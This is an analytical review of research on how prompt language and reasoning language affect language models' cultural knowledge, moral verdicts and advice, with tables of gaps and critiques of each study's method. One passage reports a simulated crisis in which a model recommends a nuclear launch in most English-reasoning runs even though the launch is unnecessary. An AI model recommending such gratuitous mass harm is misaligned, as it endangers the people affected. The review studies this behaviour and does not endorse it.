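Here $b$ is the difficulty of a question, which they assume is the same in every language, and $\theta$ is a model's ability on one set of questions in one language. Both are measured in logits. A model has a 50% chance on a question whose difficulty equals its ability, and a 73% chance on one a logit easier. When the same question appears in two languages, $b$ cancels out, leaving only the difference in ability.

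Zhang and colleagues also intend the Rasch model to correct for one set being harder than the other. It can't do that here, because the two sets share no questions and each language model has a separate ability estimate for each set. But the correction isn't needed for the gaps, because anything that makes a whole set harder in both languages cancels out too.

In Chinese, the average LocalGap was +0.48. A model with a 50% chance of correctly answering a culture-specific question in English would have about a 62% chance in Chinese. The average GlobalGap was −0.44, so a 50% chance on a culture-agnostic question in English would fall to about 39% in Chinese. The KnowledgeGap is 0.48 − (−0.44) = 0.92.

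The Chinese advantage is visible even without the correction. In the main comparison, the KnowledgeGap was positive in 98% of the combinations of model and language, but in most languages other than Chinese the LocalGap was negative or close to zero, which alone would be a reason to ask in English. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the local language nearly always gives better access to local knowledge, but that models' weak proficiency in it often hides this.

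The culture-specific prompts all began by naming the country, as in "In China", so the models didn't have to infer it. The results therefore concern access to facts, not any tendency to assume an American context.

### Resources, origin and size

Zhang and colleagues grouped the languages by how many digital resources they have, from fewest to most:

| Languages | GlobalGap | LocalGap | KnowledgeGap |
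|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu, Nepali | −1.22 | −0.27 | 0.95 |
| Bengali, Greek | −0.95 | −0.26 | 0.70 |
| Hindi, Persian, Korean, Polish, Dutch | −0.76 | −0.07 | 0.68 |
| Arabic, Japanese, Chinese, French | −0.54 | +0.22 | 0.77 |

(Some differences are off by 0.01 because of rounding.) Models lose less by working in the local language when that language has more resources. Across the 13 languages, resource level correlated at 0.84 with the GlobalGap and 0.69 with the LocalGap, but had no clear relationship with the KnowledgeGap (−0.30).

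The KnowledgeGap depended more on where a model came from. In Chinese, it averaged 1.44 for six Chinese models and 0.74 for the rest. In Arabic, it averaged 1.25 for two models from the United Arab Emirates and 0.65 for other models, and in French, it averaged 1.05 for three French models and 0.75 for others. But for two sizes of EuroLLM, a European model, it was not higher than for other models in four European languages.

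The four commercial models (GPT-5.4, its smaller version, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6) had some of the smallest proficiency penalties. In most languages they answered the culture-specific questions better in the local language than in English, so the penalty no longer hid the advantage of asking in the local language. Among open models, the LocalGap tended to grow with model size, while the KnowledgeGap grew and then levelled off.

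Zhang and colleagues also tested five models adapted to Greek, Polish, Persian or Arabic. All five had a positive LocalGap in their own language. Their GlobalGap was 0.35 better on average than that of general models, though still negative. The KnowledgeGap was larger in the Greek and Polish models but slightly smaller in the Persian and Arabic ones. Extra training seems to have improved the Persian and Arabic models' language more than their access to local facts.

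Zhang and colleagues infer that a poor score in a local language often reflects weak proficiency rather than missing knowledge. The KnowledgeGap alone can't establish that, because it compares two languages and doesn't measure how much a model knows. A model that has learned very few facts about Nepal could still recall those few more easily in Nepali.

### Translation in both directions

All the culture-agnostic questions were translated from English into the local language, and all the culture-specific ones were translated from the local language into English. Translation usually loses something, so this could produce a KnowledgeGap by itself. Suppose a model is 0.5 logits weaker in Korean than in English, recalls facts about Korea equally well in both, and loses 0.3 logits on any translated question. Its GlobalGap is −0.8, because the Korean versions of the culture-agnostic questions are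 translations. Its LocalGap is only −0.2, because the English versions of the culture-specific questions are translations. The KnowledgeGap is therefore 0.6, even though Korean gives the model no better access to local knowledge. In the Chinese case, a loss of 0.46 in each direction would account for the entire KnowledgeGap of 0.92.

Zhang and colleagues partly addressed this problem by having native speakers rate every English translation from 1 to 3 and keeping only those rated 3. The share with the lowest rating ranged from zero in Telugu to 7% in Nepali. The culture-agnostic translations had no such check, and their quality probably varies. *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) used professional translators for 14 languages, volunteers for 11 and machine translation alone for 16.

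Telugu and Nepali have the fewest digital resources of the 13 languages but the largest average KnowledgeGap. If the advantage came from facts that models learned in the local language, the gap would probably be smaller for these two languages. The results suggest that poor translations out of English contribute to the gap.

Even an accurate translation of a question can be harder to answer than the original. The Chinese surnames 张 and 章 both become "Zhang" in English, so an English question about a poet called Zhang gives the model less information about who the poet is.

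For *MultiLoKo*, Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025) collected 500 questions on local topics for each of 31 languages, and had both people and Google Translate translate them into and out of English. On questions translated from English, Llama 3.1 405B scored 5.8 points lower on average when Google Translate was used instead of a human translator, a loss of roughly 0.27 logits from a score of about 34%. Only exact answers counted as correct, so the loss might be smaller on multiple-choice questions.

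A positive LocalGap is better evidence than a positive KnowledgeGap, because only the translations into English can inflate it, and native speakers checked those. Results from Hupkes and Bogoychev's human translations also give some support for a positive LocalGap. On questions about local topics, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B scored 6.4 points higher in the local language than in English, and the 70B version scored 2.7 points higher, but Mixtral 8x22B scored 2.2 points lower. The results for chat models are less reliable, because some didn't give the bare answer the scoring requires, especially in English. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's apparent 24-point advantage in the local language is an artefact of this.

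Even the best models, when they got a question right in at least one of the two languages, got it right in both less than half the time. Each language may therefore give access to some facts that the other doesn't, as the mythology study also suggested. But rewording a question within one language changes some answers too, and Hupkes and Bogoychev don't report how many.

Memorisation could have the same effect as translation loss. The models' training data may have included the local exam questions and answers, but it could hardly have included the English translations, which Zhang and colleagues had only just made. This would raise the LocalGap. It might also help explain why Chinese models have such a large advantage in Chinese, if their developers used more Chinese exam material. MMLU probably appears more often in training data in English than in Greek, which would lower the GlobalGap.

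The assumption that a question is equally hard in every language also fails for many individual questions. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested it in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, using 103 models on Global-MMLU in English and six other languages. After adjusting for some languages being harder overall, they found that 31.8% of the tested questions were significantly easier or harder than in English, and that the average shift was 1.50 logits. These results don't show how much translation inflates the KnowledgeGap, because shifts in opposite directions can cancel out and the adjustment removes any loss common to all questions. Large shifts are a bigger concern when there are few questions to average over, and the culture-specific sets for Japanese and Polish had only 73 and 75 questions.

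### Is the baseline a fair one?

Subtracting the GlobalGap makes sense only if weak proficiency lowers a model's scores equally on both sets of questions. The sets cover very different subjects. Singh and colleagues had annotators remove the MMLU questions that require cultural, regional or dialect knowledge, which took out most of the humanities questions. Of the remaining questions, 45% are in science and mathematics and 10% are in the humanities. Working through a physics problem in Telugu probably takes better Telugu than recognising the name of a festival. If so, the GlobalGap overstates how much weak proficiency lowers scores on culture-specific questions, and the KnowledgeGap comes out too large.

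The Rasch model adds a problem of its own, because it assumes that all questions separate strong models from weak ones equally sharply. A fuller version has a parameter $a$, called discrimination, for each question:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

Suppose working in Greek lowers a model's ability by 0.8 logits, and $a$ is 1 for the culture-agnostic questions but 0.5 for the culture-specific ones. The Rasch model would then give a GlobalGap of −0.8 and a LocalGap of −0.4, and so a KnowledgeGap of 0.4, even though Greek gives no better access to local knowledge. Lucky guesses can have a similar effect if the culture-specific questions are harder, because guessing narrows the difference between two low scores. Neither problem can make a negative LocalGap positive, so neither explains the results for Chinese, French or the commercial models.

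Translated MMLU may also test different abilities from questions about local facts. In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) used 29 models to compare it with tests written in five Nordic and Baltic languages. After they accounted for model size and language proficiency, a model's score on translated MMLU still helped predict its results on Swedish university entrance and licensing exams, but it did not significantly improve predictions of how well the model knew facts specific to Sweden. The test of Swedish facts was also the only one in which models had to write their own answers, which could explain some of the difference.

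Local exams could provide a better baseline, because they also cover subjects like biology. Zhang and colleagues used only the questions that depend on local culture. If Chinese biology questions replaced the ones from Global-MMLU, both sets would be originally in Chinese and translated into English. Translation loss and any benefit from having memorised the originals would then raise both gaps and largely cancel out.

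### The same questions about two countries

Ying and colleagues avoid the mismatch in subject by asking the same questions about two countries. For example, they used a template about the age at which children start preschool to make one question about China and one about the United States, and asked both in Chinese and in English. They did this for six languages besides English, with 500 short-answer questions per country or region.

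Models answered questions about China better in Chinese, by 8.8 points on average, and questions about the United States better in English. But on questions about Iran, they scored 0.95 points lower in Persian than in English. Ying and colleagues attribute this to models such as Bloomz, which was trained on little or no Persian text.

Since the better language changes with the country, general proficiency can't explain the results. Translation could still explain part of them, because the questions about China were originally in Chinese and those about the United States in English, so the matching language always had the original wording. Evaluators gave full marks to 97.8% of a sample of the translations from English, but the lists of accepted answers were also translated. A model that named the right Chinese dish in English could be marked wrong for spelling it differently from the accepted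 answers.

Asking in the local language didn't remove models' advantage on American content either. In Spanish, seven of the eight models scored higher on questions about the United States than on questions about Spain. The difference was only one point for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Llama 3 8B scored 74.5% on the American questions and 58.9% on the Spanish ones.

To find out why the matching language helps, Ying and colleagues examined the neurons of Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They picked out the most active neurons in each layer while the model wrote its answer and called these its key neurons. They then calculated what share of the key neurons for a question in Chinese, $N_{zh}$, were not key neurons for the same question in English, $N_{en}$:

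$$p = \frac{|N_{zh} \setminus N_{en}|}{|N_{zh}|}$$

If a question has 100 key neurons in Chinese and 40 of them are also key in English, $p$ is 0.6.

In Chinese, Indonesian, Persian and Korean, Llama 3 had a higher $p$ for questions about the language's own country than for questions about the United States. It also did better on local questions in these languages than in English. Neither was true in Sundanese, a language of western Java. Spanish didn't fit the pattern, which Ying and colleagues attribute to its similarity to English. They suggest that a question in the local language activates knowledge that a question in English may not fully reach.

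The pattern could also arise because the model gives different answers in the two languages. If it answers correctly in Chinese and wrongly in English, different neurons will be active regardless of where the fact is stored. This happens more often in the cases where Chinese has the advantage. Comparing only the questions that a model gets right in both languages would remove this effect.

### When translating into English helps

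Liu and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on six standard benchmarks covering 24 languages, including mathematics problems and news summaries. The models answered either in the original language or after Google Translate had translated the text into English. With step-by-step reasoning in both cases, translation raised Llama 2's average score from 41.5 to 56.4 in languages that are common on the web and from 28.8 to 54.4 in less common ones. GPT-3.5 gained 7.6 and 17.2 points, respectively. Many of the questions were first written in English, so translating them partly undid an earlier translation.

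Exam questions written in the local language gave more mixed results. Llama 2 still gained from translation in every language. Qwen 1.5 and Yi, two models from Chinese companies, did worse on Chinese questions after translation, though translation could still help them in other languages. Liu and colleagues also tried requests that people had sent to ChatGPT, using GPT-4o to judge the replies. It rated GPT-3.5's replies higher without translation in Japanese, Chinese and Spanish, and Llama 2's higher with translation in all ten languages. The prompt language can also change the advice a model gives, which a single quality score doesn't fully capture.

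Much of the disagreement between studies therefore comes from the models they used. Translation into English helps models that read the local language poorly but hurts those that read it well. Liu and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024. The commercial models that Zhang and colleagues tested two years later mostly did better without translation, at least on questions about local culture.

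These experiments all vary the prompt language, and none of their scores depends on observing the model's internal language. The results are still some evidence against the internal-language explanation. If a model fully converted a Chinese question into English before recalling anything, a good English translation should work at least as well as the original. When the original works better, the model probably retains something specific to Chinese when it recalls the fact, unless translation loss or memorised exam questions explain the difference.

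Liu and colleagues examined smaller versions of two of their models, using a program to identify the language of the tokens at each layer. With Chinese prompts, most of the tokens in Qwen 1.5 were Chinese, while those in Llama 2 came from various other languages. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model loses less information if it works in the language of the prompt. The difference between the two models fits that idea, but Qwen's developers also optimised it for Chinese, so this comparison has the same problem as the one between Swallow and Llama 2.

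## Whether the language of written-out reasoning changes the answer

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, often in English even when the user writes in another language. Unlike a model's internal language, the language of this reasoning is visible, and researchers can set it by instruction or training. They can therefore test its effect directly by comparing a model's answers to the same question when it reasons in different languages.

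The model predicts its answer from its reasoning as well as the prompt, so a few hundred words of Japanese reasoning may act much like a longer Japanese prompt, and may likewise help the model recall local facts.

### Getting a model to reason in another language

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, compared two ways of setting the reasoning language. One adds an instruction to the prompt, such as "Please always think in German", written in German. The other writes the first sentence of the reasoning for the model, in the desired language, and lets the model continue. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen 3 14B on general-knowledge questions, with the share of its reasoning that was in the language of the prompt:

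| Prompt language | Accuracy with instruction | Accuracy with forced opening |
|---|---|---|
| English | 77% (96% in English) | 71% (96% in English) |
| German | 74% (1% in German) | 64% (89% in German) |
| Japanese | 71% (0% in Japanese) | 63% (86% in Japanese) |
| Swahili | 48% (2% in Swahili) | 24% (96% in Swahili) |

The model mostly didn't follow the instruction, while the forced opening worked but lowered accuracy. Accuracy also fell by 6 points in English, where the reasoning language didn't change, so the forced opening probably caused some of the drop. Allowing for that, the drop was small for German and Japanese and large for Swahili. The effect also depends on the model. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on reasoning from the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 lost 2 points in German and gained 11 in Bengali.

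Training can make up for the loss. In *MET*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen 3 4B moral dilemmas in six languages, each with a description of a character whose values determined the right answer (yes, no or ambiguous). Forcing the untrained model to reason in the user's language lowered its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 2.2 points on average. They then trained the model on examples of its own reasoning that had led to the right answer. The trained model reasoned mostly in the user's language without being forced, and scored 1.2 points higher than the untrained model had when free to choose its language. When the trained model was also forced to begin its reasoning in the user's language, the gain rose to 2.0 points.

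Hindi was an exception, because the untrained model did best there when it chose its own reasoning language. The training also taught the model how to handle this kind of dilemma, which could have raised its score in any reasoning language. Comparing it with a copy trained the same way to reason in English would show whether reasoning in the user's language still lowers the score.

*Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* describes how the Japanese company CyberAgent had more difficulty getting a model to reason in Japanese. Its researcher rewarded Qwen 3 8B for doing so, but after 15,000 training steps only 6 of 192 samples contained any Japanese. A version of Swallow, which is Qwen 3 trained further on Japanese text, switched completely within a few hundred steps and then reasoned in Japanese even about English questions. On most English tests of mathematics, science and coding, the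 resulting model, CAT-Thinking, roughly matched models that reasoned in English, but it did worse than they did on several Japanese versions of the tests.

### Does it help with questions about a culture?

A model might do best by choosing its reasoning language to suit each question. Ye, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *x1*, trained five open models to do this:

1. The model answers 200 general questions and translates its own reasoning into 30 languages. A copy of the model learns from these translations to reason in any language it is told to use.
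2. The original model and the copy answer 4,413 questions about customs in 45 countries and regions, reasoning once in English and once in a language linked to the place.
3. GPT-5-mini scores each answer from 0 to 10 against a note describing the relevant custom. The researchers keep the reasoning that led to the better answer and discard ties.
4. The original model trains on the reasoning they kept, along with examples in which it names the best language for a question.

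Ye and colleagues argue that this training adds no knowledge, because the models wrote all the reasoning themselves. But GPT-5-mini had a note on the right custom, so its choices passed on some information about which answers were correct. Some of the languages they linked to countries are also odd choices, such as Irish for Ireland and Maori for New Zealand, since most people in both countries write in English.

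They tested the models on English questions about food customs and on CulturalBench, with and without written reasoning. The table gives the change in accuracy after training, in percentage points:

| Model | Food, with reasoning | Food, without | CulturalBench, with reasoning | CulturalBench, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B | +4.4 | +0.5 | +1.9 | −0.3 |
| Qwen 3 14B | +2.9 | −1.3 | +3.3 | +0.6 |
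| Qwen 3 32B | +0.7 | +0.9 | +0.7 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Qwen 7B | +3.5 | +14.9 | +10.4 | +15.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Llama 8B | +2.2 | +19.2 | +3.7 | +16.1 |

The results for the two smaller Qwen 3 models support the idea that reasoning language matters, since nearly all their improvement came when they wrote out their reasoning. The other three models improved more without written reasoning, so they must have learned something from the training besides which language to use, perhaps how to answer this kind of question. Training a copy only on English reasoning selected in the same way would show how much the language adds. Ye and colleagues compared their training with ordinary fine-tuning only for mathematics.

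They also conclude that larger models still benefit from reasoning in the culture's own language. For each model, they counted the questions it got right only after training and a switch of language, then subtracted the ones it got wrong only after both changes. On the cultural tests, this net benefit stayed about the same from the smallest Qwen 3 model to the largest. But the total gain on food questions shrank from 4.4 points to 0.7, leaving the largest model little practical advantage.

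CyberAgent's results point the other way. CAT-Thinking did worse than Swallow on all three tests of moral and cultural judgment:

| Test, all in Japanese | Qwen 3 8B | Swallow | CAT-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday morality in Japan | 70.8% | 88.3% | 86.7% |
| Morality questions translated from English | 72.9% | 75.9% | 72.2% |
| Jubaku, a test of cultural bias | 92.9% | 97.9% | 85.8% |

CAT-Thinking's additional training consisted mostly of mathematics, code and logic, which may have weakened its social judgment in general. The drop on questions from English-speaking countries fits that explanation. So reasoning in Japanese may not have caused the losses, but it didn't prevent them. On everyday morality in Japan, the score rose 17.5 points after the further training that turned Qwen 3 into Swallow, much of it on Japanese text, and fell 1.6 points after the later switch to Japanese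 reasoning.

### Fewer statements, not more facts

Ye and colleagues attribute their gains to better recall of cultural norms. They gave GPT-5-mini each CulturalBench question, its correct answer and the tested model's reasoning, and asked it to extract any recalled cultural norms that supported the correct answer. They then asked it whether each extracted statement was "decisive and indispensable" for reaching that answer. Recall accuracy, the share of statements that met this test, rose by 5.7 points in Qwen 3 4B, 6.2 in the 14B version and 7.9 in the 32B version.

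This measures how useful a statement was for answering the question, not whether it was true. A true statement about China failed if it didn't settle the question, and a false one could have passed if it pointed to the right option. GPT-5-mini had also chosen the training examples, so the trained models may simply have learned to write what it rates highly.

The models also wrote fewer such statements after training. The 4B model went from 3.37 per question, of which 47.7% passed, to 2.66, of which 53.4% passed. That is about 1.6 useful statements per question before training and 1.4 after. The 14B model shows the same pattern (1.6 and 1.5). Accuracy rose because the models wrote fewer unhelpful statements, not because they recalled more useful facts.

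In one published example, the question was what to avoid during the Chinese Ghost Festival. Qwen 3 32B reasoned in English and chose getting a haircut. The trained version reasoned in Chinese and correctly chose swimming. But the English reasoning had also mentioned that swimming might be risky if spirits were near water, then dismissed the idea as uncertain. In this case, the model recalled the relevant belief while reasoning in English but gave it too little weight to choose swimming.

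### Separating the prompt from the reasoning

If a model answers differently in Chinese and in English, the cause could be the language of the question or the language of the reasoning. A crossed design separates the two effects by also testing the mixed cases, such as an English question with Chinese reasoning.

Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, used this design with nine models. The models read 847 stories from an English-language Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 1,048 adapted from a Chinese collection of moral dilemmas. For each story, the model judged whether the author had acted wrongly. The researchers measured the effect of reasoning language as

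$$\Delta_{\text{reasoning}} = \frac{|Y_{EC} - Y_{EE}| + |Y_{CC} - Y_{CE}|}{2}$$

Here $Y$ is the percentage of authors whom the model judged to be in the wrong. The first letter of each subscript is the language of the story (English or Chinese), and the second is the language of the reasoning. For Ernie, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, the values on the Reddit stories were 54.9 (EE), 33.7 (EC), 57.4 (CE) and 30.9 (CC). Changing the reasoning language shifted the percentage by about 24 points on average, compared with less than 3 points for changing the story's language.

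Li and colleagues report that, across the nine models, reasoning language had an average effect of 7.2 points on the Reddit stories and story language had an average effect of 3.5, with a similar ratio on the Chinese stories. The average effects calculated from the rates they list for each model are different for Reddit (11.3 and 7.2), so the exact ratio is uncertain, but reasoning language has the larger effect either way. Chinese reasoning usually made the models more lenient.

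The story's language and the reasoning language affected individual verdicts about equally. On the Reddit stories, Claude Sonnet 4 changed 13.3% of its verdicts when the story's language changed and the same share when the reasoning language changed. Changes caused by the story's language tended to go in both directions and cancel out in the averages, but someone who asks about a single dilemma could still get a different verdict because of either language.

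Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, crossed English and Japanese in a simulated crisis. The model advises Alpha, a fictional country with nuclear weapons, in the last round of a contest with Beta, which has none. It chooses an action from 0 (do nothing) to 10 (launch). In the main scenario Alpha controls 55% of a disputed resource and Beta 10%, so Alpha will win without launching. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched, with 30 runs per combination:

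| | Told to reason in English | Told to reason in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| English prompt | 93% | 37% |
| Japanese prompt | 80% | 7% |

The reasoning instruction made the larger difference, at 56 points with the English prompt and 73 with the Japanese one. The prompt language also seems to matter, at least when the model reasons in Japanese, although Touchent concludes that only the reasoning language drives the effect. With Japanese reasoning, switching the prompt from English to Japanese lowered the figure from 37% to 7%, and a difference that large would arise by chance only about once in a hundred such experiments. With English reasoning, the drop from 93% to 80% could be chance.

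### Culture, wording or weaker reasoning

Culture might explain some of these shifts. Japan's experience of nuclear attack could make Japanese text more cautious about nuclear weapons, and Sonnet's Japanese replies often mentioned moral costs and civilian deaths that the prompt had left out. Gemini 3.1 Pro also launched less often in Japanese (13%) than in English (53%), but it launched every time in French and Portuguese.

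Other results fit this explanation less well. Without any instruction about reasoning, Sonnet launched in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese or French. French speakers don't share Japan's history, so that history can't explain the drop in French. Five of the nine models launched in most runs in every language. Across 8,646 replies from all the models, the Japanese name for Hiroshima appeared once. Touchent suggests that the models absorbed a way of talking about nuclear weapons rather than explicit facts. This is possible, but hard to test by searching for words.

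Telling Sonnet that it "MUST think, reason, and write ALL your internal analysis" in English raised the launch rate from 40% to 93%, although the prompt was already in English. That increase is almost as large as the difference between English and Japanese reasoning. With an English prompt and Japanese reasoning, the rate was 37%, close to the 40% without any instruction, so it is unclear whether reasoning in Japanese made the model more cautious or the English instruction made it less cautious.

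In this experiment, the model may have written its reasoning after making its decision. The required reply format lists a message, then the action number, then the reasoning. If the model followed that order, the visible reasoning could only justify a choice already made. Sonnet may also have done hidden reasoning before it replied, in a language that Touchent couldn't observe.

The moral verdicts have a similar problem. The instruction to reason in Chinese told the model that it was "a native Chinese speaker", which is a hint about culture as well as language. Ernie's results on the Chinese collection suggest that such hints affect the verdicts. When the stories were in Chinese, Ernie never followed the instruction to reason in English, yet it judged 43.6% of authors to be in the wrong under that instruction and 31.5% when told to reason in Chinese. Since it didn't reason in English either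 time, the 12-point difference must come from something else in the instruction.

Li and colleagues tried to remove the hint by asking three models to answer in Chinese but apply the same moral standards as in English. This reduced the number of changed verdicts by 12% to 33%. They used only 30 stories, though, and for two of the three models the reduction was a single story.

Li and colleagues had models rate how prominent harm, loyalty, authority and other moral considerations were in each story, then estimated how much each one affected the verdicts. The order of importance stayed nearly the same between languages (an average rank correlation of 0.88), but the overall severity changed. If reasoning in Chinese brought in Chinese values, the order should have changed too, so the difference looks more like a shift in the threshold for blame than a change in moral values.

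Some individual replies do refer to a particular culture. In one Reddit story, a woman objects when her sister and brother-in-law, who are staying with her, shower together. When the story and the reasoning were both in English, the model said she was wrong to object. When both were in Chinese, it sided with her, saying that shared bathing is awkward in "Chinese family culture", although nothing in the English original suggests that the family is Chinese. The translations may have encouraged this, since they sometimes replaced Western references with Chinese ones. For example, YouTube became the Chinese app Xiaohongshu.

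Weaker reasoning could also explain some of the leniency. The Chinese reasoning had about a quarter as many characters as the English, and more lenient verdicts tended to come with shorter reasoning. Chinese needs fewer characters to say the same thing, so the difference in content is smaller than the character counts suggest. Weaker reasoning is a less convincing explanation in the nuclear crisis. In the examples Touchent prints, Sonnet correctly worked out in both languages that Alpha was already winning. It launched in English to remove any uncertainty and held back in Japanese because a launch was unnecessary.

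Testing an unrelated language would help separate these explanations. Researchers could have a model reason about Chinese customs in Chinese, English and Arabic. If Arabic helped as much as Chinese, the benefit would come from approaching the question differently rather than from a link between Chinese and China. The *x1* experiments can't show this because they compared English with only one other language per question.

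### What the middle layers do meanwhile

A model that writes its reasoning in Japanese may still favour English words in its middle layers, as Llama 2 did when it wrote Chinese. A model that writes its reasoning in English may also favour another language in those layers. Li and colleagues state that they control only the language of the written reasoning, not the computation behind it.

The study of CAT-Thinking is the most direct evidence on how the language of written-out reasoning relates to a model's internal language. It used the logit lens to compare CAT-Thinking with Swallow at the first word of their reasoning about English science questions. The two models had similar shares of English and non-English tokens in most layers. They differed only in the last few, where Swallow shifted toward English and CAT-Thinking toward other languages. Training had therefore changed the language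 of the reasoning but had little effect on the share of English tokens in the earlier layers.

*Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* nevertheless suggests that the change affects more than the surface text, partly because CAT-Thinking's early layers seemed to contain mostly Japanese tokens, while Swallow's contained many Chinese ones. The lens can't measure this difference reliably because the two languages share many characters. It could have missed a shift from Chinese to Japanese, but it should have shown a large shift away from English.

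Written reasoning doesn't fully determine the answer, even when it is in the user's language. Zhao and colleagues swapped reasoning between prompts in different languages and found that accuracy still depended on the language of the prompt. They also cut the reasoning short or inserted errors to see whether the answer changed. Models relied on their reasoning less in English than in other languages, and larger models relied on it less than smaller ones. Changing the reasoning language may therefore have less effect in larger models, regardless of what happens in their middle layers.

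None of these experiments counted how often a model gives the American answer when the question names no country. Researchers could ask in Japanese for the emergency number and have the model reason in English in some runs and in Japanese in others. If English reasoning produced 911 more often, the reasoning language would contribute to the American default. But a model reasoning in English can also write that the user is probably in Japan, which would make the prompt almost like one that names the country. The test should also record whether the reasoning mentions a country, because that could matter more than the reasoning language.

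## Values and advice: what surveys and judges can show

Researchers can mark a model's answer right or wrong when they ask for Japan's police emergency number, but not when they ask whether someone in Japan should accept an arranged marriage. To find out whose values a model expresses, most compare its answers with survey results, and some have another model score them.

The usual source is the World Values Survey, which asks people around the world about religion, family, work and politics. Its seventh wave has 259 questions, according to *Aligned but Flattened*. Another source is the psychologist Geert Hofstede's 24-question survey, which scores each country on six dimensions, including individualism. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) covered 20 countries and found that models aligned most closely with the United States, by a wide margin.

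### Advice that favours the individual

People more often ask a model for advice than for its opinions. For *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026), Jeripity Venkata wrote ten dilemmas, such as whether to leave a degree chosen by one's parents or give up a career after marriage. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered them for users from ten countries. For countries other than the United States, each dilemma had three versions: in the country's main language, in that language with a sentence such as "I am from India" added, and in English with that sentence added.

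Two other models, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3, scored all 840 replies from 1 (strongly collectivist, putting family or community first) to 5 (strongly individualist). Jeripity Venkata averaged their scores and subtracted a reference value for the same country, taken from a World Values Survey question on a related subject. On average, the advice scored 0.76 points higher, or more individualist, than the reference values. The gap was widest for the wife's career (+1.85) and slightly negative for challenging a manager (−0.26).

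The published scores and references give these averages for seven of the countries (some gaps are off by 0.01 because of rounding):

| Country | Advice | Survey reference | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 3.91 | 2.05 | +1.85 |
| Russia | 3.96 | 2.76 | +1.19 |
| China | 3.65 | 2.50 | +1.15 |
| India | 3.04 | 2.22 | +0.82 |
| United States | 4.23 | 3.58 | +0.65 |
| Mexico | 3.69 | 3.52 | +0.17 |
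| Japan | 3.68 | 4.11 | −0.43 |

Jeripity Venkata names Nigeria and India as the countries with the largest gaps, but Russia and China have larger gaps than India. India received the least individualist advice of all the countries. The American gap is close to the overall average, so the models weren't simply repeating Americans' survey answers.

The references are doubtful. On divorce, Nigeria's is 1.00 and Japan's is 5.00. Jeripity Venkata describes these as the ends of the survey's response scale, but that would require every Nigerian respondent to have chosen one extreme and every Japanese respondent the other. More likely, the calculation set the lowest country average to 1 and the highest to 5. A reference of 3 would then not mean "balanced", as the judges' 3 does, and subtracting one from the other would tell us little. Japan's reference is 5.00 for four of the ten dilemmas, so no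 advice on those four could produce a positive gap. That may explain much of Japan's negative average gap, which Jeripity Venkata attributes to outdated stereotypes of the country.

Some references may concern the wrong subject. The audit uses survey question 71 for deference to authority and 75 for gender roles. *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) uses the same survey, and every question it lists between 62 and 87 is about trust or confidence, including 77 and 78, which are about confidence in companies and banks. Questions 71 and 75 probably are too.

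Comparisons that leave out the survey are more reliable. Stating the country lowered the average score in the main language from 3.94 to 3.74, and then switching to English made almost no difference (3.71). As in Veselovsky and colleagues' experiments, stating the country had more effect than changing the prompt language. With the country stated, Claude's advice was slightly less individualist in the local language than in English, and Gemini's was slightly more so, by 0.14 in each case. Only three models were tested, so either result could be chance.

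### Does a Chinese prompt bring out a Chinese style of thought?

Psychologists have found average differences between East Asians and North Americans in how they describe scenes, explain behaviour and value emotions. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, looked for the same differences in models. They gave eight tasks in Chinese and English to American models (GPT-4o and the image generator DALL-E 3) and Chinese ones (Ernie 4.5 and the image generator iRAG), with 100 runs per combination. The tasks produced 18 measures:

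| What varied | Matched the human pattern | Conflicted with it | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's country of origin | 7 | 9 | 2 |
| Prompt language | 8 | 7 | 3 |

The models added more objects to landscapes when prompted in Chinese than in English (10.7 against 8.9), which fits the finding that East Asians include more context. But when they described a picture, they mentioned fewer background objects in response to Chinese prompts (10.1 against 10.9).

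An average can also hide opposite effects. One task listed three things, such as a seagull, the sky and a dog, and asked which two belong together. East Asians more often pair the seagull with the sky, because of their relationship, and Americans with the dog, because both are animals. The two models' average preference for relationships was almost the same in Chinese (7.10) and English (7.04). But the published figures imply that GPT-4o scored higher in Chinese (about 8.9) than in English (about 7.3), while Ernie scored lower in Chinese (about 5.3) than in English (about 6.8).

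Hu and colleagues conclude that models have an unstable "machine culture" of their own, but some of the results have a simpler explanation. English prompts raised the ratings for both excited and calm emotions, so they may just have made the models more effusive. The study also used only one wording per task, and running it 100 times can't show how much another wording would change the result. In the task about explaining behaviour, the colleague who keeps arriving late is called "Z" in the English version but has an ordinary Chinese name in the Chinese one. The study tested only one text model from each country, so any difference between GPT-4o and Ernie may have nothing to do with nationality.

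### The same advice in six languages

In *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, Jain and Chopra (2026) wrote 20 questions, such as how to sleep better or invest savings, based on real chatbot conversations. Five open models answered each one ten times in English, Chinese, Hindi, Brazilian Portuguese, Swahili and Hebrew. A judge model, Command A, rated the Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew answers consistently lower than the rest.

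The researchers translated some English answers into Hindi and some Hindi answers into English to check whether the judge was marking answers down for being in Hindi. The answers first written in English still scored higher. This is good evidence that the Hindi advice was worse, though they ran the check for only one of the three languages.

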